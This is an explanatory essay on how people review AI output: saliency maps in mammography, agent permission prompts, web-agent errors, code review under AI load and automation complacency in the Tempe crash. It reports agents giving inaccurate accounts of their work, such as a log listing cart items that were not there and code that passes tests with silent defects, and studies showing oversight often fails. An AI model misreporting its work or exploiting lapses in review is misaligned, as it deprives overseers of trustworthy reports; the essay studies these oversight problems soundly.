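Researchers can at least test whether a saliency map points at the lesion. In one benchmark that Pesapane, Rotili and their co-authors describe, radiologists drew boxes around the lesions in mammograms, and the researchers counted how often the hottest point of the map fell inside a box. It did so 41% of the time for Grad-CAM, and 30% and 35% for two related methods. The figures were almost the same when the model had correctly detected a cancer, so even then Grad-CAM's hottest point missed the lesion more often than not.

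When a saliency map misses the lesion, a reviewer can't tell whether the map misrepresents the model or the model really used something else in the image. Using something else isn't always a fault. Models that predict cancer several years ahead seem to rely on general features of the breast, such as its density, because there may be no lesion to find yet.

A saliency map can also highlight the right region when the model's answer is wrong. Pesapane and colleagues describe a model whose maps still highlighted the relevant parts of lesions at outside hospitals, although its accuracy on some tasks declined there.

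A saliency map that highlights a mass doesn't show whether the model responded to the features that make the mass malignant, so *Different BI-RADS breast cancer diagnosis using MobileNetV1 and vision transformer* goes too far when it treats a match between maps and lesions as proof that its model relies on medically relevant patterns. The paper also reports that the maps of normal mammograms showed low activation across the whole breast, and considers this appropriate. But a model that missed a cancer and called the scan normal would probably produce a similar map, because it wouldn't have responded strongly to any part of the scan.

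### Reasons, evidence and similar cases

A heatmap is only one way to explain an answer. The table compares it with three others.

| Explanation | What the reviewer gets | How it can look right when the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | A place to look | The model misread what it found there |
| Written reasons | Statements to compare with the image | They are the usual reasons for the usual answer |
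| Cited evidence | A particular slice, measurement or line in the record | The evidence is real, but the model ignored something that outweighs it |
| Similar past cases | Examples with known diagnoses | They resemble this case in ways that don't matter |

A vision-language model can easily give written reasons for its answer, but it generates them in the same way as the answer, so one language prior can shape both. For example, a model that wrongly says a three-legged peacock has two legs can add that it sees one on each side of the body. The reasons may also have little connection to the rest of the output. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, replacing a model's description of the image often left its stated confidence almost unchanged.

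Cited evidence is different because the reviewer can examine it directly, without trusting the model's description. If a draft links "8 mm nodule" to a slice of the scan, the reviewer can open that slice and measure the nodule.

### The Milan experiment

The best recent evidence on heatmaps comes from *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* (*European Radiology*, 2026), a study that Filippo Pesapane led at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, with a category suggested by an AI, and with both the suggestion and a Grad-CAM heatmap, with at least a month between conditions.

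The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category. They chose a single step because it made a suggestion wrong but still plausible, so these errors were much closer to errors that match expectations than to odd ones.

With six readers, this produced 360 readings with a wrong suggestion in each AI condition. In half of them, the radiologist saw the suggestion before deciding, and in the other half the radiologist decided first and could then revise.

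| | Suggestion only | Suggestion and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestion came first, and the radiologist followed it | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Wrong suggestion came second, and the radiologist gave up a correct reading for it | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The heatmaps were associated with about half as many errors of both kinds. When the suggestion came first, the two least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of the wrong suggestions without heatmaps and 20.0% with them. The two most experienced followed 30.0% without heatmaps and still went wrong in about one in six altered cases with them. When the researchers had not altered the suggestions, accuracy was 86.2% without AI and 90.1% with AI and heatmaps, so the radiologists were not simply rejecting whatever the AI suggested.

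The researchers' adjusted analysis gives a smaller effect than the table does. The adjusted odds ratio for following a wrong first suggestion is 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71), compared with about 0.38 from the counts alone. "Half" may therefore slightly overstate the effect, although the direction is the same.

### Two other explanations for the result

AuntMinnieEurope calls the three conditions "sequential" and lists the heatmaps last. If every radiologist followed that order, they had already read the same mammograms twice before seeing the heatmaps, once with an AI that was wrong in at least 30% of cases. A gap of a month makes it hard to remember a particular scan, but the radiologists could still remember that the software makes mistakes.

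The source of the heatmaps matters even more, because the researchers altered the suggestions. If they kept the model's original heatmaps, a heatmap could conflict with the altered suggestion. For example, if the model rated a mass as suspicious and the researchers lowered the rating by one category, the heatmap would still highlight the mass, giving the radiologist a good reason to look again and doubt the lower rating.

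A real prior-driven error comes with no such clue, because the same computation produces both the answer and the map. To the extent that the unaltered maps revealed the errors, the experiment measured how well radiologists can use a correct map to overrule a wrong label. But the clue may have been faint, since the maps for neighbouring categories could look much alike.

A better test would have more than six readers, use cases that the model really got wrong, show the maps it produced for those wrong answers, and randomise the order of the conditions. The Milan researchers say their study demonstrates the direction of the effect but does not estimate how often these errors happen in screening, where an AI would be wrong far less often and far fewer than half of the scans would show cancer.

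In advice to trainees for AuntMinnieEurope, Pesapane wrote that a saliency map "indicates where, not why" and can make a wrong assessment feel more convincing. He wants radiologists to treat an explanation as a reason to look again and never as reassurance.

### Experiments in which explanations helped little or did harm

An earlier mammography experiment used similar errors and found no comparable benefit. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) had radiologists classify both breasts in 15 mammograms, using suggestions they believed came from an AI. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong, six by one category and two by two categories. The researchers randomly assigned radiologists to receive no explanation, a heatmap, or a heatmap and a list of attributes such as the density and margin of a mass. Radiologists in all three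 groups tended to follow the suggestions, whether right or wrong.

A senior radiologist, not a model, drew these heatmaps, marking the area most likely to look pathological. They too could have conflicted with a wrong suggestion, so the pilot is some evidence that a sensible map isn't enough to reveal a wrong category. But the radiologists had to press a button to see the heatmap, and some may have rarely done so. In a second experiment, everyone could use both kinds of explanation, and some participants first watched a video about AI's strengths, its pitfalls or both. The videos made little difference either. The two experiments together had only 92 participants in seven groups, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

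A larger experiment tested explanations that should have revealed the AI's errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The researchers deliberately biased some of the AI models, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as bone.

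The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The biased models lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them, and the gap between those two drops could easily be due to chance. With the ordinary models, accuracy rose by 2.9 points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. So the clinicians mostly failed to use the heatmaps to catch the bias, even though a heatmap that highlights bone is poor support for a diagnosis of pneumonia. Few of them specialised in reading X-rays, and radiologists might have done better.

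In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster and colleagues had 220 physicians read chest X-rays with AI advice and compared two kinds of explanation for that advice. Some physicians saw the relevant area marked on the X-ray, and others saw similar images from past cases.

| AI advice | Physicians correct, area marked | Physicians correct, similar cases shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

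Marking the area made correct advice more useful, but when the advice was wrong, the physicians got about three-quarters of the cases wrong, whichever explanation they saw. Every physician saw some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done better with none. Dratsch and colleagues' experiment has the same limit. Its radiologists did badly when the suggestion was wrong, even though the interface could display a heatmap, as pictures from RSNA show.

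The clearest sign of harm comes from *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers checked X-rays of arms and hands, mostly for fractures. They judged each image first without help, then with a heatmap, and learned the AI's diagnosis only after seeing all the images in the examination.

On examinations that showed pathology, average accuracy fell from 66% to 58% after participants saw the heatmap, then rose to 72% after they saw the diagnosis. Students' accuracy fell the most after the heatmap, from 63% to 51%. The heatmap didn't help even when the AI was right. Over all the examinations on which it was, accuracy was 49% both before and after the heatmap. This may be because participants had to guess what the AI had concluded. If the heatmap highlighted an area away from the fracture,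 they might have taken that as a sign that the bone was fine.

Rainey and colleagues collected these results in 2021 with an AI that was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations and would be unusable today. About 43% of participants looked at the X-rays on a mobile phone. People's responses to heatmaps may have changed less than the software has. Participants' trust in the AI fell after only three examinations each, from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers. If the heatmap condition came last in the Milan study, a similar loss of trust could have helped the radiologists in that condition.

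### What little is known about written explanations

The heatmap experiments provide little evidence about how reviewers respond to the paragraphs that current vision-language models write. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

The study of radiology residents by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues came fairly close to testing whether explanations help, because a short written interpretation accompanied each AI risk estimate. The text didn't stop wrong estimates from leading to worse treatment plans. But no group saw the estimate without the text, so the text may have helped, hurt or made no difference.

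*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports another experiment, in which residents explained why they had changed their assessments after seeing the AI's output. They sometimes changed a category because the AI had highlighted a finding they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. The same output could therefore lead one resident to re-examine the image and reassure another who didn't look again.

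### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Two papers on human–AI decisions offer an account that fits most of these results. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefit, as they do with other checks. The researchers tested this with mazes in which a simulated AI told people which exit was correct and was sometimes wrong.

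When an AI gives an answer to a maze without an explanation, a person can check it only by solving the maze. If the AI also draws its route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, which is much less work when the maze is hard. Across five experiments with 731 participants, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation saved them enough effort or when a correct answer paid more. Explanations that were hard to follow helped less.

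Fok and Weld similarly argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation is useful only insofar as it lets a person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation. A faithful account of the model's reasoning may satisfy a developer's curiosity but not help a reviewer who can't use it to check the answer.

A drawn route is unusual because it contains everything needed to prove the answer right or wrong. A heatmap contains much less, and its value depends on the error:

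| AI error | What a heatmap saves the reviewer | What is left to do |
|---|---|---|
| Marks a harmless structure | Most of the search | Judge one place |
| Finds the lesion but misjudges it | Most of the search | Judge the lesion without help |
| Misses the lesion | Nothing | Search the whole image |

This would explain why marking an abnormality tends to help people who might not have found it themselves. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment by Susanne Gaube's group in which annotated advice on chest X-rays significantly improved the accuracy of internal medicine and emergency physicians, but improved that of radiologists only slightly. When the advice was right, Prinster's physicians also did better if it marked an area than if it showed similar cases. In both experiments, the hard part may have been finding the abnormality,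 which the marks did for the physicians.

The Milan result is harder to explain on this account. The AI's altered suggestions put mammograms one category too high or too low, and knowing which areas influenced the model shouldn't make it much easier to choose between neighbouring categories. But if the maps came from the unaltered model, reviewers could have quickly checked each suggestion against its map, and the account would predict the improvement. The weak result in Rezazade Mehrizi's pilot, where a radiologist drew the maps, would then be hard to explain, unless too few people opened them.

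An explanation can make an answer more believable even when it doesn't make the answer easier to check. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues describe two ways this might happen. Busy people may pick out the parts of an explanation that support what they already meant to decide, or they may assume the system is sound just because it presents something sophisticated.

In the invented figures from the section on effort, a check takes 2 units of effort and corrects 60% of errors, each of which does 100 units of harm. A link to the right slice might reduce the effort to 0.5 units. Checking would then be worthwhile even if only 1% of outputs were wrong, because it would prevent 0.6 units of harm on average. An explanation that merely sounds good leaves the effort at 2 units. If it also convinces the reviewer that the error rate is 2% when it is really 5%, the reviewer expects a check to prevent only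 1.2 units of harm and skips it, although it would have prevented 3 on average.

### A typical answer with a typical explanation

Suppose a model misses a rib fracture and reports a normal chest, much as MedGemma did with Gichoya's patient. When asked to explain, it writes that the lungs are clear, the heart is of normal size and the bones are intact. A radiologist would expect these reasons for a normal chest, and the first two may well be true. The reviewer has to inspect every rib to discover that the third is false, just as they would without the explanation.

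Other explanations would be no better here. A heatmap might highlight almost nothing, or faintly highlight the lungs. If the software showed similar past cases, it would probably retrieve chest images that are similar by the model's own measure, most of them normal. The same failure to detect the fracture could produce all of these outputs, so their agreement with the answer would be very weak evidence that it was correct. But a reviewer could easily count them as separate confirmations.

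A correct reason can support a wrong statement. Med-Gemini reported overinflated lungs and flattened diaphragms on a frontal chest X-ray, which would naturally explain the "increased ap diameter" it also claimed to find. A doctor who accepted that reasoning would be more confident in a measurement that the model could not have made from that view.

Here, cited evidence could have exposed the error in seconds, without the reviewer needing to know how the model reached its answer. If the software had been required to link each finding to the image that shows it, the reviewer would have looked for a side view and found none. If the model had linked the finding to the frontal view instead, any radiologist who opened the link would have had reason to question it.

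Omissions are harder to catch, because a draft can't link to a finding it leaves out. The software could show an enlarged view of each region it calls normal, including every rib, and prompt the reviewer to confirm that each one is normal. That would give the reviewer a chance to see the fracture, but checking every view might take about as long as reading the X-ray without the AI.

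## Reviewing the work of software agents

A software agent is an AI model that acts on a computer, for example by running commands, editing files or clicking through web pages. It may take hundreds of steps before anyone looks at the result, and an early mistake can affect every later step. The person supervising it therefore has far more to check than a doctor comparing one draft report with one scan.

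### What the reviewer sees

Suppose a clerk asks an agent to enter a supplier's invoice into the company's payment system. The invoice, an online form, gives the amount as $4,200 and the currency as "CAD", Canadian dollars, in a small separate box. The agent misses the box and selects US dollars, which is right for nearly all of the company's other suppliers. It then reports that it has entered the invoice for $4,200.00, scheduled the payment for 30 June and found no errors in the form. At an exchange rate of 1.40, the company will pay 1,200 US dollars too much.

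The clerk may see several kinds of material before the money leaves the bank:

| Material | What it contains | How the error looks |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Steps the agent proposes before it starts | "Open the invoice, copy the details, schedule payment" is sensible, and the misreading hasn't happened yet |
| Permission prompt | A request to approve one action | "Submit this form?" looks like every other request to submit a form |
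| Action log | A list of clicks and entries | "Currency: USD" appears, as it does for most invoices |
| Screenshots | Pictures of the screen during the work | One shows "CAD" in a small box, and a later one shows "USD" |
| Summary | The agent's account of the result | "$4,200.00" matches the number on the invoice |
| Code change | Lines the agent adds to a program, if it automates the task | The program uses US dollars by default, as many programs do |

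Only the screenshot of the invoice contains the evidence against the entry. The mistake could be most expensive in the code change, because the program would repeat it for every Canadian supplier.

### Permission prompts and plans

Claude Code is a programming agent that, in its manual setting, asks the user to approve its actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

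A 97% approval rate can be consistent with careful review. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who objected to nothing else would approve 99.9% of commands. To find out what users miss, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced the text of one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it, an escape rate of about 86%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

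The result is more worrying because these commands were odd errors. People who approve an obviously dangerous command are unlikely to question a routine form with the wrong currency, though the experiment didn't test this. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Those who had clicked through 50 prompts may also have been less careful from the start. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

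Plans may get more scrutiny because they are less frequent and easier to judge. A user can compare a plan with what they want without opening another document. But many rejections probably reflect a preference for a different approach, so the 39% figure doesn't show that users are good at finding factual mistakes in plans.

As people gain experience, they approve fewer actions one by one. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

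Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, although an agent that never stops to ask also gives its user more occasions to interrupt. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some of these problems are easy to see while the agent works, but the clerk, watching an agent fill in an invoice at a normal pace, would have no such reason to stop it.

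### When people notice a web agent's mistakes

For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer.

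In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six users noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, and Washington residents pay different prices. Only two users noticed this, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

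Several participants checked the agent's work only if something in the final result looked unlikely. An estimated ticket price in the middle of a sum looks plausible, and so does an invoice in US dollars.

People step in when they see an agent break a requirement they remember. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that ignores an instruction to find shoes under $100. Participants also corrected agents when they saw them go against unstated preferences, such as a brand of toothpaste. In both cases the user already knew what the right result should look like. By contrast, a clerk may know that an invoice should go into the system without knowing its currency.

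### Why a summary is a poor check

In another task from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a user added side dishes to a pizza order. The user believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart, but the cart contained only two.

A summary has the same weakness even when it accurately describes what the agent did. In the invoice example, the agent first misreads the invoice as being for 4,200 US dollars. It then uses that reading to fill in the payment form and write the log and the summary. All three agree, so a clerk who compares the summary with the log will find a match and may take it as confirmation, although both contain the same mistake.

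An agent's summary is part of its output, so a clerk who reads only the summary, however carefully, has not checked the work against the evidence. That check requires looking at something the agent didn't write, such as the invoice.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether better summaries would help reviewers. Twelve people judged finished tasks using three designs: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written explanation with links to screenshots, and a checklist of requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions.

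| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Explanation with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each design came with its own three tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the tasks may account for some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. The flowchart, which put the process first, did worst. The invoice agent's process was also reasonable, since the agent opened the right invoice, copied the details and saved them.

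The list of assumptions is the most promising part, because it can show the reviewer that the agent guessed a price. But an agent can list only what its software recognises as an assumption, so if it has misread "CAD", the list will not include that error.

Even a checklist can repeat the agent's mistake. The researchers wrote these checklists by hand and ticked any requirement that the agent's log recorded as complete, even if the agent had not completed it. Software that builds a checklist from the log would do the same.

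In a third study, 12 people used a new interface based on these findings. They found errors faster than with the original display, but their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were also about 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right.

Screenshots are better evidence than the agent's own words, but only if the reviewer opens the right one and notices what it shows. Participants often left some unopened. The software also took some screenshots before the page had loaded or without scrolling to the relevant part, and the researchers had to replace these by hand.

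### Code that passes its tests

Programmers can write automated tests, a form of evidence that a clerk usually lacks. These tests run the code and compare its results with the expected ones. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the code is wrong but the tests pass.

In one study, 36 people each received six short programming tasks and an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it failed the tests, and in two it had a silent defect, an error that the tests didn't detect. According to the instructions, the tests covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee correct code.

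Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, an escape rate of 61%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to the fix rate. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest.

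Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so five more minutes of checking might not have caught the missed defects. Participants who fixed a defect also spent a larger share of the task not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

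A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. When a task with a silent defect came straight after one that had failed its tests, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects. When a correct task came between the two, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Still, it fits an earlier interview by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which one user said they didn't go through much of an agent's work "unless it is not working".

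Feedback may have helped more. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed, which nobody does in ordinary work. The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, although practice may explain some of the gain.

### Code review when output doubles

Software companies usually have a second programmer review a change before merging it into the product. The author submits the change as a pull request, and the reviewer can comment on it, ask for corrections or approve it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

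The data covered 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 who were active for at least three months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total volume of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
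| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed more code in total than before, but they couldn't keep up. On these figures, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no other person had reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The records don't show whether an approval without comment followed a careful reading or a quick glance. Automated reviews may not make up for the missing human review. A study cited in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) found that AI assistance helped reviewers find more minor problems but didn't increase the number of serious ones they found.

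Reviewers did not seem to give code less scrutiny because an AI wrote it. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to receive a human review. They also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first review to a decision. On public projects, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments than human ones, although all five agents' requests merged faster on average. By contrast, *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by a human and an AI together closed without any explicit review.

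Whether people review a pull request may depend more on who submits it than on whether AI helped write it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that across 224 organisations, people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. Pull requests from people who run many agents had the lowest review rate, at below 30%, or 40% in projects that were active throughout.

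### Why a flat revert rate settles little

At He and colleagues' company, reverts fell slightly as a share of pull requests. A revert undoes an earlier change, often because that change caused a problem, so one might expect more reverts if weaker review had let many more errors through. The merge rate also changed little, slipping from 91% to 85%, but it is an even weaker measure of quality because lenient reviewers would approve bad changes too.

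For a revert to happen, somebody has to notice the error after the reviewer has missed it. This invented example shows two ways in which the revert rate could stay the same:

| Per 1,000 changes | Before | Later, review equally good | Later, errors harder to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Corrected in review | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Missed in review | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Noticed later and reverted | 20 | 20 | 20 |
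| Still in the product | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The revert rate is 2% in every column, but in the last column the errors look so normal that reviewers and later users of the code miss more of them. A change that crashes the product may be reverted within the hour, while one that pays Canadian suppliers in US dollars could last for years. With 3.1 times as many changes, 20 undetected errors would become 62 even if reviewers caught the same share of errors, and 124 if the errors became harder to see and reviewers missed twice the share.

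He and colleagues also found that developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the codebase within 7 or 14 days of merging an AI-written change. But the researchers estimate that AI, at April 2026 usage levels, multiplied bug fixes per developer by 2.6 and all pull requests by only 1.8. The data don't show whether the additional fixes were for old bugs or new ones. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop, and the evidence supports little more than that.

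Longer-term studies give mixed results. He et al. cite earlier work that found lasting increases in code complexity after open-source projects adopted the AI coding tool Cursor, and other work that found more rewriting of agent-written code. They also cite a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it. Complexity and rewriting are only indirect measures of undetected errors. A company could measure undetected errors more directly by tracing later failures to the pull requests that caused them, then comparing the pull requests that people had reviewed closely with the rest.

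### Tests, undo and monitoring instead of approval

Many developers would reply that approving every step is the wrong goal. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. The results on permission prompts support this view, since an approval that catches one dangerous command in seven offers little protection and interrupts the work. By contrast, a test checks the thousandth change as thoroughly as the first. Programmers can also restore an earlier version of their code, and only 0.8% of the agent actions in a sample of about a million appeared irreversible. (Claude, Anthropic's own model, made that classification.)

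This argument is strong for errors that make something visibly fail, provided somebody can still repair the damage. Participants in the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment readily recognised faulty code when the tests failed. The argument also holds for normal-looking errors that a team has anticipated. If somebody writes a test with a Canadian invoice, the test will catch the wrong currency more reliably than a tired reviewer would. But if the agent writes both the program and its test from the same misreading, the test will expect US dollars and pass.

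Being able to undo an action helps only if somebody notices the error in time. The clerk can correct the currency with one click until 30 June, but after that, recovering the money depends on the supplier. A count of irreversible actions can therefore understate the risk, because a reversible entry may lead to an irreversible payment.

Sometimes reviewers can see an error but have no time to stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 incidents, and in 60 of them people had no real opportunity to stop the action before it took effect. In another 42, someone recognised the problem but failed to regain control. These counts cover reported failures, so they don't show how often agents cause such problems, and they probably omit errors that nobody noticed.

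Monitoring outcomes has a similar gap. A supplier who received too little would complain within weeks, but one who received 1,200 dollars too much might say nothing. Comparing payments with the suppliers' own statements would catch both mistakes, because the agent didn't write the statements.

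## Supervising robots and automated vehicles

The clerk with the Canadian invoice has until 30 June to correct the currency, but someone supervising a moving machine may have only a few seconds to correct a fault before the machine hits somebody. All three steps in the escape-rate formula therefore have a deadline. The supervisor also has no finished output to check, and must judge from the machine's movement so far what it is about to do.

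### The time budget

A supervisor prevents the harm if:

**time to notice + time to decide + time to intervene ≤ time available**

The time available runs from the first visible sign of trouble to the moment harm would occur if nobody acted. The time needed to intervene includes the machine's own response, such as braking.

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, provides figures for an example. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (19.7 metres per second) and was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact when an attentive driver could have been expected to see the pedestrian. At a steady speed, it would have covered that distance in 3.8 seconds. With maximum braking, it could stop in just over two seconds. A car that brakes steadily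 to a stop covers half the distance it would have covered at full speed in the same time, so braking uses up only about 1.1 of the 3.8 seconds. The first three times in the table are invented.

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Notice the pedestrian | 1.0 |
| Decide to brake | 0.5 |
| Move a foot to the brake | 0.3 |
| Brake to a stop | 1.1 |
| **Total needed** | **2.9** |
| **Available** | **3.8** |

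This driver has 0.9 seconds to spare. A one-second glance at a screen would use all of it if the glance began just as the pedestrian came into view. At 75 mph, the same driver would need 3.7 seconds and have only 2.2, so they could not stop in time even if they were paying attention.

### Experiments on automation complacency

Automation complacency means monitoring a system less closely because it has been reliable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they considered the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed.

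For some people, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant rate were substantially worse at detecting the automation's failures. Tiredness alone can't explain the gap, because both groups had worked for the same time. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. So they could see the failures, but often missed them when they had other tasks.

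Some of the people whose automation performed at a steady level had automation that was always poor. The experiment is therefore better evidence that steady performance makes people less watchful than it is evidence that good performance does.

In 1996, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman came closer to the conditions of supervising a very reliable machine by testing people on a single automation failure per session. On the more demanding tasks, people were less likely to notice the failure if it came late, after a long run of faultless operation. The NTSB similarly concludes from the wider literature that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. This matches the prevalence effect in image reading.

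Failures can also do more damage when the automation does more of the work. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance, but people coped worse when it failed, especially if it had been choosing actions and not just presenting information. Someone who has only been watching needs extra time to work out what is happening before they can decide what to do and take over.

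Moray and Inagaki's objection applies to much of this research, because a missed failure doesn't prove that someone looked too seldom. Parasuraman and colleagues' participants also had an aircraft to steer, and may have had good reason to concentrate on that. Definitions of complacency don't settle the matter, since the NTSB cites one that describes it as a kind of self-satisfaction and another as insufficient attention. For a moving vehicle, the time budget gives at least a rough standard of sufficient attention, because it limits how long a supervisor can safely look away.

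### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera that faced the employee.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
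|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that she will move along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle that isn't moving | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, but holds back its response for one second | Looks up at about 1.0 |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow down gradually | |
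| 0.02 | | Turns the steering wheel |

Uber had designed the one-second delay to reduce false alarms and give the operator time to take over. But the system didn't warn the operator until 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react. It also wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so it never classified the woman as a pedestrian.

The operator was streaming a video on her phone for the whole trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone. She glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

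It is less certain whether the automation caused the distraction. The video footage meets Moray and Inagaki's demand for evidence of how often someone looked, and on the figures above a three-second glance was far too long. But there is no comparison with how the operator drove an ordinary car, and she set up the phone before the drive started. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitored well when they had no other task, but the Tempe operator, who had little else to do, gave herself one.

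The car's behaviour would have given her no reason to look up. It kept to its lane at about 44 mph, as it would have on an empty road, and Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. In this sense, the error matched what she expected. Anyone watching the road could have seen the danger, but someone relying on the feel of the ride would have noticed nothing wrong until the last second.

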